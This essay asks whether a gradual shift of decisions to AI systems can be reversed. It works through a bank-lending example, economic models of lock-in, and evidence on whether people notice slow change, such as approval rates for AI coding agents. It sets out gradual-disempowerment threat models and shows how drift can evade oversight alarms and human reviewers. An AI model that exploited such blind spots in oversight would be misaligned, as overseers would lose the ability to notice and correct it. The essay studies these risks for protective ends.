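# Can a gradual shift of economic and institutional decisions to AI systems be reversed?

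## How decisions pass to AI systems and what taking them back would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in decisions that people in firms and public bodies used to make by themselves, such as which applicants to interview or which insurance claims to pay. The change usually comes in steps. For example, a bank's managers add a tool that advises loan staff, find it useful, and let it do a little more the next year. The question is whether the people in charge could undo these steps if they turned out badly, or whether going back would by then be impractical or impossible.

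One view is that slow change gives people time to notice and correct mistakes while they are small. The opposing view is that each step removes some of the means of correction. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe AI systems that start with emails and administrative tasks, go on to supervise whole departments, and end by running supply chains too large for any person to manage. Every step looks sensible when someone takes it, because it saves time or money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that replacing people with AI step by step could end in a permanent loss of human influence, without any seizure of power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take that possibility seriously but argue that handing over decisions does not by itself amount to permanent loss, since people may keep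 effective decision rights, other options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

Whether people keep these things depends on details that words like "control" and "irreversible" tend to obscure. Following a single decision from start to finish shows these details.

### One loan, four arrangements

Delegation means letting an AI system make, or in practice settle, a decision that a person or group used to make. A bank might receive 144 loan applications a day from small businesses. Its twelve loan officers would each read twelve files, spending about forty minutes on each.

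The bank then buys a system that scores each application. The officer sees the score, reads the file and decides. At this point the bank has formal control, which is the legal or contractual right to override, change or withdraw the system. It also has effective control, which is the practical ability to use that right without too much expense or disruption and still get a working result. An officer who thinks a score is wrong can ignore it immediately, and the applicant still gets a competent answer. Even so, some delegation may have begun. If officers defer to the score whenever they disagree with it, the system is in effect making the decisions they sign.

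A year later the bank moves to approval by default, so the system's recommendation takes effect at the end of the day unless an officer objects. Three officers now cover all 144 files, with ten minutes for each, and the other nine move to sales. The officers have the same rights as before, but using them is harder because an objection takes time and a written reason, while agreement requires no action. Some researchers fear that people generally will become thoughtless "approvers", as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* calls them. The bank is still in a good position to have people read every file again, because the nine officers who moved to sales still work there and know how to do it.

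In the third arrangement, the system approves or refuses each application at once, and one remaining officer checks 2% of its decisions afterwards, about three a day. The bank can still overturn any refusal, adjust the system or cancel the contract. But in practice it now controls its lending overall rather than individual loans, and that control depends on the sample. If the system wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred, an officer who recognises every wrongful refusal on sight will find two on average in 200 files, which take about fourteen weeks to check, and has a 13% chance of finding none.

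Then the last officer retires, the bank does not fill the post, and an outside firm audits the sample. The contract with the supplier is unchanged, and the board can still end it on ninety days' notice. If it did, applications would pile up because nobody at the bank could judge them. The bank has lost its fallback capacity: the people, skills, records and procedures needed to carry on a function without the AI system. It still has all its original rights, but in practice it can use them only to buy a different system or stop lending.

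Under the contract and the rulebook, the bank was as much in charge at the end as at the beginning. The system decided every loan in both the third and fourth arrangements, and the difference between them lay in the staff. How much a system does alone is therefore a separate matter from how easily people could take over from it, and a system that does more alone can even be easier to take over from. A bank that automates nine loans in ten and has officers decide the tenth may find it easier to go back than a bank whose officers sign everything but have stopped reading.

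Nothing forces a firm through all four arrangements. Many may stop at advice for good, and some will skip straight to automatic decisions.

### How far delegation had gone in 2026

The available figures mostly count how many businesses use AI. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Between 17% and 20% said yes from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share had reached 24.6% by the survey covering 21 September to 4 October, according to a table of Census results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share averaged about 41% over six surveys, according to Willison's calculation from the same data in *The U.S.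 Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Willison also notes that the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so older, lower figures are not part of the same series.

A survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026 comes closer to measuring delegation because it covered AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a piece of work on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

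These adoption figures measure whether firms use AI, not whether they have handed control to it. The bank with twelve officers and an advisory score would answer yes to the Census question, and so would the bank with no officers. Other surveys give some hint of which is more typical. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over three years. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, two thirds of AI-using firms used it solely to augment tasks, and only 2% of firms reported AI-related job cuts.

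This suggests that, at least up to early 2026, firms often took advice from AI but seldom handed decisions over to it entirely. It is weak evidence, however, because a firm can hand over a decision without dismissing anyone, as the imaginary bank did when it moved nine officers to sales. In the working paper, firms that used AI in more business functions and had invested more in running it were more likely to report job cuts. Once the researchers controlled for those two factors, individual workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to cuts. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that the headline share of firms "using AI" could stay the same while the kind of use that replaces people grew.

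### What counts as taking a decision back

A reversal returns a decision to people. It is easily confused with other remedies available to firms that run into trouble with an AI system. Suppose the bank discovers that its system refuses creditworthy applicants from one district. The supplier could retrain the model (repair), or the bank could switch to a rival supplier (replacement) or pay the applicants it wrongly turned away (compensation). It would be a reversal only if the bank put loan officers back in charge of the decision.

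Reversal may not be the best of the four remedies. When the fault is in one model, a repair is likely to be quicker and cheaper, and applicants may fare better than they would with loan officers who have their own prejudices. But a bank can keep repairing and replacing its system without a person ever deciding a loan again. A headline that a company has "dropped its AI" could describe any of these remedies, so it is poor evidence about reversibility unless we know who made the decisions afterwards.

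The reversibility of any shift depends on four things: how much money and effort a reversal would take, how quickly it could happen, how complete it could be, and who could carry it out.

- What does it cost? The bank would have to recruit and train officers, and would lose some customers to lenders that answer faster. Applicants bear part of the cost too, in longer waits.
- How long does it take? With nine former officers in the sales department, perhaps a week. With none, perhaps two years, during which the bank must either leave the system running or stop lending.
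- Who can do it? An officer can override one refusal and a board can end a contract. Yet a board may be unable to act alone if its competitors stay automated. Kulveit and colleagues expect that firms which insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that do not. A regulator who bound all banks at once would remove that obstacle, so the same arrangement can be out of reach for one firm and within reach for a legislature.
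- What does it restore? New officers may decide loans again without deciding them as well as the old ones did. Or the bank may return only its largest loans to people and leave the rest as they are.

The answers often differ, so combining them into a single score would be a mistake. A reversal that costs little money may still take years, for instance when all it requires is waiting for trainees to gain experience. The low cost does little to help someone whose livelihood depends on the decision in the meantime.

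### Why a firm may stay with a system it would not choose again

Economists use the word hysteresis for a gap between the conditions that cause a change and those that would reverse it. A small calculation shows how the gap arises.

Suppose a bank would pay $30,000 once to switch from loan officers to AI and $150,000 to switch back, and the interest rate is 10%. If the bank expects a yearly saving or loss to last forever, it values it at 10 times the yearly amount. It therefore switches to AI when AI would save more than $3,000 a year, and returns to officers only when AI costs over $15,000 a year more than they would. These thresholds are the yearly interest on the two switching costs. Anywhere between a $3,000 saving and a $15,000 extra cost, the bank keeps whichever it already has.

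| Year | Yearly saving from AI | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Keeps its loan officers |
| 2 | 5 | Switches to AI and pays 30 |
| 3 | 0 | Stays with AI |
| 4 | −10 | Stays with AI |
| 5 | −16 | Returns to loan officers and pays 150 |
| 6 | 0 | Keeps its loan officers |

The saving is zero in years 1, 3 and 6, but the bank uses AI in one of those years and officers in the other two, because its choice depends on which it was already using. In year 4 the bank stays despite losing 10 a year, because leaving would cost it more.

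Year 4 is a case of lock-in, a state that persists because leaving it costs more than staying, even for people who would not choose it if they were starting again. Lock-in differs from dependence, which is the loss an organisation or society would suffer if it suddenly lost an AI system. In year 2 the bank may already depend heavily on its new system, but it is not locked in, since it would choose the system again. Most hospitals depend on mains electricity in this harmless sense. A change is strictly irreversible if no amount of money can bring the old state back, for example because the last person with some necessary knowledge has died or someone has destroyed the only records. In the calculation, the cost of return would then be infinite and there would be no lower threshold.

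The distinction helps in reading the gloomier forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a stage of "irreversible entanglement", in which a society cannot disentangle its infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. They compare it to a power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. By the definitions used here, that is extreme dependence combined with severe lock-in. Someone could in principle reduce the harm of reversal by building up fallback capacity in advance. But for people who cannot bear that harm when they need to reverse course, such lock-in is irreversible in practice. A society could also pass its point of no return, after which reversal is no longer feasible, before anyone noticed a loss of control.

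The figures of 30 and 150 come from ordinary business expenses. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) lists the costs that a firm cannot recover once it has entered a market, such as hiring workers and setting up a service network, and the costs of leaving, such as severance pay. For the bank, severance pay for loan officers is part of the cost of adopting AI, and recruitment is part of the cost of going back. The cost of going back is also unlikely to stay the same. On the day after the switch, it might be only 30 because the officers are still on the payroll, and the bank would then go back as soon as AI cost it an extra 3 a year. Every 10 added to the cost of going back adds 1 to the yearly loss the bank will accept before it does so. Staff who lose their skill through lack of practice would raise that cost without any manager deciding to raise it. Increasing returns, where a technology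 becomes more attractive as more firms use it, would increase the saving from AI itself.

So far the bank has believed that today's saving will last. In reality it cannot know, and Dixit (1989) showed in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* that this uncertainty widens the band. In his model, a firm can enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves unpredictably, following a random walk. A firm outside the market holds something like an option to enter, and a firm inside holds an option to leave. Using either option means giving up the chance to wait and see. The firm therefore enters only when the price exceeds its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost by some margin, and leaves only when the price falls by some margin below its running cost minus the interest on the exit cost.

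The same reasoning applies to the bank. Suppose the saving has no trend and its yearly changes have a standard deviation of 2. The band is still centred at −6, and its half-width h solves h − tanh(βh)/β = 9, where 9 is the half-width without uncertainty and β is √(2 × 0.10)/2, or about 0.224, so h is about 13.5. The bank now adopts AI only when the saving reaches about 7.5, instead of 3, and returns only when the extra cost reaches about 19.5, instead of 15.

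Dixit found that the effect is significant even when switching costs are small, and the bank example shows this. If switching cost only 1 in either direction, a bank sure of the future would switch once the yearly saving or loss reached 0.1. With the same uncertainty as before, it would wait until the figure reached about 1.9. Low switching costs are therefore less of a safeguard than they seem, as long as managers can believe that next year may be better.

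Uncertainty delays the adoption of AI as well as the return to officers, which matters when this result is cited as a reason for alarm. Dixit's (1992) survey of the theory, *Investment and Hysteresis*, describes how firms hold back from investments that already look profitable and also stay in business for long periods while absorbing losses. Firms don't always delay leaving, however. In *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, Weeds (1999) modelled a research project with unpredictable results and found that a firm may abandon it rapidly as profitability declines, sometimes while it could still expect a profit. A bank's six-month trial of a lending system is arguably closer to that research project than to an established business. If so, the many AI trials that firms start and drop are weak evidence of how easily they would leave a system in full use.

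All these models assume that a firm knows what its choice costs and counts only its own costs, a limitation that matters more for AI than for most investments. Harm to wrongly refused applicants is not included in s unless someone makes the bank pay for it. If that harm came to 20 a year, a bank with a private loss of 10 would still not go back, even though the total loss of 30 is twice the loss that would justify paying 150 to do so.

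### Three hard cases

Suppose the bank with no loan officers can choose among six competing suppliers of AI systems and switch between them in three months. It then does not depend on any one supplier, so it can bargain over the price and insist on repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki count replacement options among the things that let people keep their agency. But switching suppliers does not return loan decisions to people, and the bank would find that as hard as it would with a single supplier. Switching also protects the bank least when the systems share a fault. Six systems that learned from the same past loans may reject the same creditworthy applicants, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that reliance on shared models can make failures coincide.

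In a different case, the law lets any caseworker at a public agency override the system that awards a benefit, but no caseworker still knows the benefit's rules. The agency has complete formal control but lacks effective control as defined above. Margaret Mitchell, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and that when something fails, "There's no human you can point to who can fix it." The caseworkers could still suspend every decision, or pay every claim, until the trouble passes. These measures are useful in an emergency, but they would not provide a working benefit system, and the harm or expense would soon become unbearable. The loss of control is not strictly irreversible if the rules exist in writing and some former caseworkers are alive and willing to teach. The agency could then regain effective control, but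 how much money and how many years that would take are open questions.

In the third case, a lender has withdrawn its system and officers decide every loan as well as their predecessors did, so the reversal is complete. One of the people the system wrongly refused was a woman who closed her shop because she could not get credit and lost her house the year after. The lender can pay her compensation, but it cannot give her back the shop as it was or the years in between. The delegation was still reversible, since the lender reversed it, even though some of its effects cannot be undone. Reversibility, as the term is used here, applies to the arrangement and not to everything that happened under it.

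So it also matters when a reversal happens. At 144 applications a day and 250 working days a year, a system that wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred turns away 360 people a year who should have had a loan. If a bank could put its officers back in charge within a week but takes three years to realize that it should, it will have wrongly refused more than a thousand people by then.

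## Whether people notice slow changes in who decides

Before people can take a decision back from an AI system, someone has to notice that the system is now making it, or is making it badly. One argument is that slow change makes this easier. If a bank automates its lending over ten years instead of one weekend, its managers read forty quarterly reports along the way, and any of them could lead a manager to question the change. The opposing argument is that people compare each report only with the one before it, so nobody may notice how much forty small changes add up to. Researchers call this a shifting baseline, because people's idea of what is normal changes along with the thing they are judging.

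Noticing who decides is also easier than noticing harm. Officials knew that computers were producing the debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the shortfalls in the British Post Office's Horizon accounts, yet the harm went on for years.

### Experiments on gradual change

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, put 76 people in a role like an auditor's. Each participant saw sixteen pictures of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside, and had to sign or reject the estimate. By signing, they declared that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the true amount. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round that the first group's estimates jumped.

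Over the last six rounds, both groups saw identical estimates. The group that had watched the estimates rise gradually signed 52% of the time, and the group that had seen them jump signed 24% of the time. Money doesn't explain much of this difference. A participant earned 4% of any estimate signed, or 56 cents on $14, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check that would cost $5 if the estimate was wrong. Signing was therefore worth about 6 cents on average in both groups.

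In a second experiment, 74 people made their own estimates after twelve rounds of checking other people's. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, against $10.23 for the others. Taken at face value, this means the gradual rise had changed what they believed the right answer was, as well as how willing they were to sign a wrong one.

These results now deserve very little weight. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original results, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report the sources of the data in their joint papers. The site also records that he never had access to the raw data for any of the paper's four studies.

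Experiments have given mixed results on whether small acts of dishonesty lead to larger ones. Big Think describes one in which people solved problems for money over several rounds. Of those who could cheat for small sums first, 60% cheated in the final round, where the reward was largest, compared with about 30% of those who had no earlier chance to cheat. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports on four other experiments whose results count against the idea of a slippery slope. People who cheat know what they are doing, so these studies provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would notice a gradual change in someone or something else.

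Better evidence of shifting baselines comes from research on the weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and Lehner, 2019) compared temperatures across the continental United States with what people wrote about the weather in more than two billion social media posts. People commented on unusual temperatures at first, but did so less when the same temperatures came back year after year. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly the past two to eight years. Extreme temperatures still made the tone of their posts more negative even after people had stopped remarking on them, so people had apparently not adapted to the conditions.

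If people get used to automated decisions as they do to extreme temperatures, the number of complaints is a poor warning signal. Loan applicants who have never dealt with a loan officer may stop remarking on unexplained refusals, even though the refusals hurt them just as much. But even for weather, it is uncertain whether a change in what people post reflects a change in their opinions. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the study doesn't show whether finding temperatures less remarkable affects how people think about climate change.

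Whether people notice a slow change also depends on how it is presented. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), some participants saw a town's temperatures over the years and others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two records, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the same work. Across 799 participants, those who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher, which puts the average person in the lake group above about two thirds of the temperature group. Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that a yes-or-no record has this effect because it creates an illusion of a sudden shift.

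A bank's board might likewise take more notice of a yearly answer to "Did a person read most of our loan files?" than of a percentage that falls two points a quarter. However, the effect in the experiments was moderate, and the participants had no stake in the town. A yes-or-no answer can also mislead, because even large changes in the share don't affect it unless they cross one half.

### An alarm that never sounds

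Firms can build a shifting baseline into their own monitoring. Suppose a bank makes 10% of its lending decisions without human review, and that share rises by 2 points a quarter until it reaches 90% ten years later. The bank's risk department has set an alarm to sound whenever the share is more than 6 points above its average over the previous four quarters. The alarm never sounds, because the share is never more than 5 points above that average.

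| Quarter | Share without review | Average of previous four quarters | Gap from that average | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 18% | 13% | 5 | 8 |
| 20 | 50% | 45% | 5 | 40 |
| 40 | 90% | 85% | 5 | 80 |

The alarm never sounds. From the fourth quarter on, the previous four quarters are 2, 4, 6 and 8 points below the current one, so the current share is always 5 points above their average, which is less than the 6-point margin. An alarm that used the same margin but compared the share with the original 10% would sound in the fourth quarter, when the share reaches 18%.

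If the rise is steady, the gap from a four-quarter average settles at 2.5 times the quarterly increase. The department's alarm therefore sounds only if the rise is more than 2.4 points a quarter, and it would not sound at all if the bank spread the change from 10% to 90% evenly over at least eight years and four months. If the department averaged the previous six quarters instead, the alarm would sound in the fifth quarter, but it still would not sound for a rise of 1.5 points a quarter.

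Once an alarm measured from the original level has sounded at 18%, it will sound every quarter until someone resets it or learns to ignore it. If the board resets it to the current level each time, it will sound once a year for ten years. The directors could easily approve all ten rises, because each is only 8 points above a level they have already accepted. The baseline would still shift, but the board would be moving it instead of the software. Printing the original level on every request would at least remind the directors, at the tenth alarm, that the share has gone from 10% to 90% and not just from 82%.

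The optimistic argument is right that slow change gives more warning, provided that somebody recorded where it began and compares the present with that. In the same example, when the second alarm first sounds, people still review 82% of decisions, and nine years of the shift lie ahead. If the bank had gone from 10% to 90% in a single quarter, both alarms would have sounded only after the change was complete.

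### Why good results can hide a loss of influence

An alarm can also detect changes only in the figure it tracks, and the figures that managers and governments watch most closely tend to measure results. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy, or even become wealthier, while their share of economic influence shrinks. Rapid growth could mask the change, because output and incomes would look healthy throughout. On a smaller scale, a bank that automates its lending may lend more and answer applicants sooner. The directors would be right to welcome both results, but they couldn't tell from them who made the lending decisions.

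The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, looks more useful because it measures what the reviewers do, but a fall in it has two opposite explanations. Suppose officers at the bank handled 36,000 files a year and overrode 4% of the system's recommendations in the first year and 1% in the third.

| | Year 1 | Year 3, if the system improved | Year 3, if the officers became less careful |
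|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 5% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Wrong ones that officers catch | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Override rate | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 360 | 90 | 1,440 |

The override rate in year 3 is 1% either way, although one explanation means sixteen times as many wrong decisions as the other.

The bank can find out which is true by adding 50 invented files to the officers' queue, each with a recommendation that experienced lenders agree is wrong, and counting how many the officers catch. They should catch about 40 if they are as careful as before, and about 10 if their attention has lapsed as in the last column. Chance would usually shift either count by no more than six, so the bank would be unlikely to confuse the two results. The bank can also use the test to estimate the system's real error rate, as long as officers seldom override a correct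 recommendation. If they override 1% of files and catch 20% of planted errors, about 5% of the recommendations are wrong.

This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the errors in the fifty files were obvious, the catch rate would make the officers look better than they are. Officers who know about the tests may also read more carefully, which would be good for applicants but would make the catch rate a poor guide to how they read before the tests began. A more serious limit is that the bank cannot plant a kind of error that none of its own experts would recognise. A bank whose last loan officer has retired would have to hire outsiders to write the test.

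### How closely people check AI agents as they gain experience

Programmers who use AI agents leave a detailed record of how much they check the agents' work. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software. By default, the user must approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that other companies use through Anthropic's programming interface.

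According to a summary in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic found that the agent's stretches of independent work at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stretch hardly changed, and a summary on the website jc-aiwiki puts it at about 45 seconds.

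Anthropic describes the trend in automatic approval as gradual and says it suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that users may be changing the settings to suit how independently they want the agent to work as they learn what it can do. The trend may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged roughly five a day or more. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

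Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newer users did, which suggests they had not just stopped paying attention. According to jc-aiwiki, the rate rose from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that they interrupted more during complex tasks. Many users seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in. But some of the increase may be mechanical, because a user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Watching is also weaker protection when an action does its damage at once, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

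Approval rates are harder to interpret. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), a blog post, attributes to Anthropic the finding that users approved 97% of requests to run a single command, and concludes that the prompts have become rubber stamps. Resilient Cyber gives a figure of 93%. A high approval rate is ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate. Users would approve 97% of commands if 3% were bad and they caught every one, but also if 10% were bad and they caught three in ten. Neither figure comes with a count of the bad commands users approved.

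To find out how experience changes reviewers, researchers need a comparison group as well as a record over time. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) argues that a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading because people who did not use AI in the same way would also have changed through practice and the passing of time. Claude Code users gained experience in the same months that Anthropic released new models, so part of their growing trust could have been a sound response to a better product. However, jc-aiwiki reports that the longest stretches of work grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model.

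Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also discuss a study of medical trainees that is more worrying than any approval rate. The trainees received advice from an AI system with a systematic bias, and later reproduced the bias in decisions they made without it. They were also slightly more accurate on cases where the AI had been right, so the advice had taught them something useful too. Reviewers who have learned a system's mistakes could read every file with full attention and still miss them. Testing reviewers with planted errors would reveal this problem only if someone who had not learned from the system decided which answers were correct.

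### Measuring influence across an economy

Kulveit and colleagues propose several society-wide measures of human influence, including AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. The labour share already has a long record, and they put it at around 60% of US GDP for over a century. A sharp fall would be a useful warning, but it could also have causes unrelated to AI. The labour share doesn't measure how much AI earns either, because national statistics count the income an AI system generates as income of the company that owns or uses it.

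They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. The adoption surveys come close to this, but they count firms rather than decisions. Counting decisions would require rules for which ones are "major" and when a system "primarily" makes one. Without a test such as planted errors, a firm whose executives sign whatever the system recommends could truthfully report that people make all its decisions.

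Unsupervised AI spending is probably the easiest of their measures to put into practice, because a payment leaves a record and a company can check whether a person approved it. A company could calculate the figure from its own accounts, but a national total would require companies to report it in the same way. Anthropic's data on automatic approval are at best a partial substitute, because they cover actions instead of money, come only from Anthropic's customers, and are published only if Anthropic chooses to.

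Kulveit and colleagues propose less direct measures for politics, including the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether people can still understand the law. Legislatures wrote confusing laws long before AI, so high complexity would prove little, but a sharp rise after officials began drafting with AI might be informative. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a way to distinguish helpful assistance from a harmful loss of influence, and that nobody has established at what level human influence becomes critically weak.

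An alarm can work without that answer because it only has to show how much has changed. It needs a starting level that stays comparable with later measurements, and a statistical agency can accidentally lose that comparability, as the Census Bureau did when it broadened its question about AI.

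## Whether slow adoption gives time to learn and correct

A bank can tell that an AI system has taken over decisions from its loan officers by comparing how it lends now with how it lent before. It may take years longer to learn whether the change was a mistake, because a five-year loan can go bad near the end of its term. Slow adoption protects the bank only if the bank finds out while it can still put officers back in charge. Whether it finds out in time depends on how people learn that a technology does harm, and the economists who have modelled this disagree.

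### The case for small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic argument for gradual reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, compare the result with what they had expected, and adjust, because changing everything at once leads to bigger mistakes that are harder to trace to a cause. The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar view in 1959 by studying how officials work. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that his incrementalism had two parts. Policy moves by small changes from the existing state of affairs, and the people it is likely to affect take part and keep adjusting to one another, which helps prevent the worst mistakes of central planning.

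A bank that automates 2% more of its lending decisions each quarter is moving in small steps, but loan applicants have no say in them.

Goodin and Waldner (1979) examined the limits of the argument in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All*. Small steps teach people something only if the effects show promptly, if no threshold or delayed effect lies ahead, and if people can undo a step that turns out badly. Lending meets these conditions poorly:

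- The bank eventually sees which of its approved loans fail. It never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its own accounts hide one of the two kinds of mistake.
- If a harm takes two years to appear, a bank moving 2 points a quarter will have moved another 16 points before it sees the effect of the first step.
- Cutting the loan staff from twelve officers to one may do no visible damage, because one officer can still train others. Losing the last officer is a step of the same size with a much larger effect, and nothing in the earlier cuts would have warned the bank.

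Large steps aren't better in general, since a bank that automates all its lending in a weekend faces the same delays and thresholds with more at stake. But a long shift isn't enough either, because the bank also has to see the effects of one step before it takes the next. Moving from 10% to 90% automation in forty quarterly steps takes ten years. Five steps of 16 points, each followed by a two-year pause, also take ten years, but a harm with a two-year delay shows up before the next step. However, each of these larger steps exposes more applicants to a mistake nobody has discovered yet.

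### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that people could usually learn in time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody then knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Everyone now knows about the pollution, but such changes have become difficult.

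Collingridge thought technologies become hard to change because many other things come to depend on them and would have to change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason: groups form that have an interest in keeping a technology, and they obstruct efforts to control it.

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict a technology's effects in its early years, so he advised people to make later change easier. They should keep alternatives available and prefer decisions where they can find mistakes quickly and undo the harm, both at little expense. He identified several features that make a technology inflexible, all of which nuclear power has, including long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

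An AI lending system has almost none of the signs that a technology will be hard to correct. A bank can install it in months, pay by subscription and cancel on ninety days' notice. Yet a bank with no loan officers would need perhaps two years to go back, because the organisation around the software has become hard to change. Anyone who applies Collingridge's advice to AI therefore has to look at staff and procedures as well as the product.

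Croy objects that the advice is hard to use. Keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and the right amount to spend depends on how likely and how serious the mistakes are. Collingridge himself says that nobody knows either in the early years. The mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy makes a weaker proposal, that developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue and rely more on prediction as experience grows.

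The objection is weaker for a bank than for a car maker in 1908. The bank knows the salaries of three officers, so it knows what keeping them in practice would cost. Although it does not know how much harm they would prevent, it can at least ask whether the protection is worth that cost.

The dilemma also has exceptions. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) gives the examples of freon and leaded petrol, which governments pushed out in favour of alternatives that cost more at the time. Petrol cars were harder to displace. People had known for decades that these cars polluted more than electric ones before any significant switch began.

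### If time alone reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman model the argument for delay. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster occurs at an unpredictable time, and every sector using the technology suffers damage from then on. Each of those sectors has a probability η of being unable to switch back to the old technology.

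At the start, society puts the chance that the technology is dangerous at µ. A dangerous technology produces its disaster at a rate of λ a year, so every year without one is mildly reassuring. By Bayes' rule, the belief changes at the rate

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ).

In the numerical example, the believed probability that the technology is dangerous, µ, starts at 20%. The rate λ is 0.05 a year, so if the technology is dangerous, this takes 20 years on average to become apparent. At first, µ falls by 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

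A sector that adopts a year earlier gains a year of any extra output, but it also accepts a chance of µλη that the disaster comes in that year and leaves it stuck with the new technology. With η at one half, that chance is 0.5% in the first year and about 0.08% by year 40. It is best to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as the risk falls. The table uses their formula and numbers. Damage in a stuck sector ranges from one to five times its output, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and the two technologies start out equally good.

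| Year without a disaster | Belief that the technology is dangerous | Best share of sectors using it, if it improves 2.6% a year | Best share if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. At the lower rate of improvement, no sector should adopt for the first 18 years, partly because a technology no better than the old one offers little benefit to offset the risk.

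Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result, shown in the last column, is that after the first decades, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a better technology does more harm in the sectors that cannot abandon it. Rapid improvement also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, and a short delay loses little of that value. The result reverses where damage is small compared with the benefits.

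Private firms would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own loss from a disaster is the square root of society's loss, both measured in multiples of output. If society would lose four times output, the firm would lose only twice output. At the lower rate of improvement, it would adopt around year 29, about eleven years before it should. A sector that should adopt last may even adopt first. For example, disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company.

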